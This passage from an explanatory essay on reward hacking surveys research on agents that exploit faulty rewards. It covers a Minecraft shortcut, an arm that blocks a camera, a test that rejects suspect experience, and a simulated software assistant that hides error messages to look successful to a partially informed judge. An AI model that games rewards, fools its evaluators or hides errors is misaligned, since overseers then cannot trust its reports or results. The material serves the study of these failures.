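The NetHack repair shows that the two diagnoses can lead to the same fix. The input was misleading, but rewriting the reward solved the problem. This was easy because the game keeps track of whether the character is hallucinating. A camera image doesn't record whether the arm is in the way. A program could work that out from the joint angles and the camera's position, but this requires the calibration that Hertweck and colleagues wanted to avoid.

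Designers can also make a later reward depend on the real object. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent that found a way to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. The reward program counted the item, but the agent could not use it, so a phantom crafting table could not help it make a pickaxe. The agent adopted this shortcut when it started from a general model of human play, but not when it started from a model with more training on the early game, where people make real tools. Once an agent regularly earns the larger rewards that require real tools, it would miss out on them by taking the shortcut. DeepMind's lifting reward also required the real block, but the practice policies received none of it.

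#### Rewarding an estimate of the world

If the input is at fault, the designer can base the reward on an estimate of the world instead of the latest image. Everitt and colleagues discuss a 2012 proposal by Bill Hibbard to make the reward depend on the agent's beliefs. An agent that plans ahead can keep a running summary of its observations to predict what it will observe next. This summary may include the likely position of a hidden object, so it could work like an object tracker and remove the gain from covering the block.

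The proposal works only if the observations sometimes reveal how the task is going, because the summary cannot contain information that never arrived. The reward program must also interpret the summary correctly. Otherwise, the agent can game the reward again by seeking out beliefs that the program misinterprets. Finally, the agent must have no reason to interfere with the model that forms its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest an agent that plans as if its present model will remain in use, so that it gains nothing by changing later versions. They offer these as design principles and do not test them in experiments.

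Even a perfect estimate would not mend a positive-only reward, which an arm can exploit without hiding anything.

#### Letting the learner reject an experience

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, instead train the learner first on experience that contains no exploits. From this it learns a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action, and a value function, which estimates future reward. When a later reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the learner checks the new experience before storing it.

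For each check, the learner makes two temporary copies of itself. In the usual settings for the grid puzzles, both copies train for 5,000 updates, one with the new experience and one without it. Each copy then acts in 20 test runs of 30 steps, and the learner scores the runs with its *present* reward model and value function:

score = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ²⁹r₂₉ + γ³⁰ × (estimated value of what follows)

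This sum uses predicted rewards rather than the rewards the environment would give. If the copy with the new experience scores lower, the learner discards the experience and restarts the episode. In effect, the learner rejects experience that would lead to behaviour with lower reward under its current predictions.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the score is always within ε of the true return, the check rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. But small errors in the reward model add up over a run. With their discount factor of 0.95 and 30 steps, an error of 0.1 per step can shift the score by about 1.6, even if the value function is perfect.

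They tested the method in seven simulated environments:

| Environment | How the agent can earn unintended reward |
|---|---|
| Box Moving | Press a square that gives a false bonus, while pushing the box the wrong way |
| Absent Supervisor | Take a forbidden shortcut when nobody is there to penalise it |
| Tomato Watering | Step into the bucket |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Flip a switch that makes rocks more valuable than diamonds |
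| Reacher | Hold a robot arm's tip in one small region |
| Ant | Hit the ground hard at speed, which triggers a simulated motion-sensor fault |
| HalfCheetah | Run fast with the front end low, which triggers a simulated optical-flow fault |

None of the environments uses camera images. On a real robot, an optical-flow sensor measures movement from images, but these environments model the sensor's fault as a formula that adds a bonus to the reward. This is a fair model for a learner that receives only the final number, and it makes it even harder to distinguish a faulty sensor from a faulty reward.

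In all seven environments, the method performed about as well as a learner that received the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the false one. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the three robot tasks. But much of the benefit may come from the clean starting data. A simpler learner that froze its reward model after the initial training and then accepted every experience matched the true-reward learner in five of the seven environments. The check made a clear difference in Absent Supervisor, where the simpler learner's performance collapsed.

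The tomato puzzle is the closest to a covered camera. The method worked there only when Opryshko and colleagues supplied a model that tracked the real tomatoes during the test runs. When the model also counted tomatoes as watered because the bucket made them look watered, the check could not distinguish real watering from apparent watering. So for this kind of interference, the method still needed an estimate of the true state.

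Clean starting data would also have been hard to collect with DeepMind's arm. Opryshko and colleagues could use random movements for their robot tasks because these hardly ever triggered the exploits. DeepMind's arm, moving randomly, would often pass in front of the cameras, so a reward model trained on the recordings would learn to predict reward for covering pixels. A designer might instead begin in a simulator that leaves the arm out of the reward camera's image, much as Opryshko and colleagues removed the bucket for the initial training. But the test runs would then need a model that tracks the block when the gripper hides it, and the designer could use that model to compute the reward instead.

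### Judges who see only part of the scene

When people supply the reward, they first have to interpret the input. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where a judge sees only part of what the agent does. It assumes that the judge forms a belief about the hidden part and compares attempts by their expected return under that belief. Standard training treats these comparisons as though the judge had seen everything, so it favours the policy with the highest *estimated* return, which may differ from that policy's true return.

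They define two errors for each attempt:

overestimation = max(0, estimated return − true return)

underestimation = max(0, true return − estimated return)

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation and average estimated return are both higher than a reference policy's. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation and true return are both lower than the reference policy's, for example because the agent spends too much effort proving that it did well. Neither definition refers to the agent's intentions or distinguishes a fault in the judge's belief from a fault in the agent's effect on the view.

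The grasping robot from 2017 can illustrate this with some invented numbers. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1. When the robot tries to grasp in plain view, it succeeds 60% of the time and the judge can see the result, so the true and estimated returns are both 0.6. When it holds its hand in front of the object instead, the judge thinks there is a 70% chance that it has a grip. The estimated return is then 0.7 but the true return is 0, an overestimation of 0.7. Training favours the fake grasp, which meets both conditions for deceptive inflation. If the judge put the chance of a grip below 60%, training would favour the real attempt.

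Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two problems must appear whenever partial views lead training to the wrong policy. They assume that a given state always produces the same observation. Suppose policy A has the highest return by the judge's estimate, policy B has the highest true return, and neither policy has both. A then has a higher estimated return than B and a lower true return, so the estimated return minus the true return is larger for A. For any policy, this difference equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. A must therefore have more overestimation than B, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification.

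A natural remedy is to tell the learning program what the judge can see and how the judge infers what it can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations of a software assistant that could hide error messages or produce needlessly long logs. Standard training chose the wrong policy in all four. Training with the added information found the best policy in three, one of them by luck according to their theory. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors.

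The correction can fail because two different outcomes may produce the same observation. The judge's choices then reveal only a weighted average of the two outcomes' values, and many different rewards fit the same choices. These rewards can favor different policies, unlike rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping, which never changes the best policy. The correction also requires an accurate model of the judge's beliefs, which is hard to obtain for a complicated scene. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many judgements from partial views, which are easy to collect, with a few from full views, which are harder to collect. For a grasping robot, the full views could come from extra cameras around the object.
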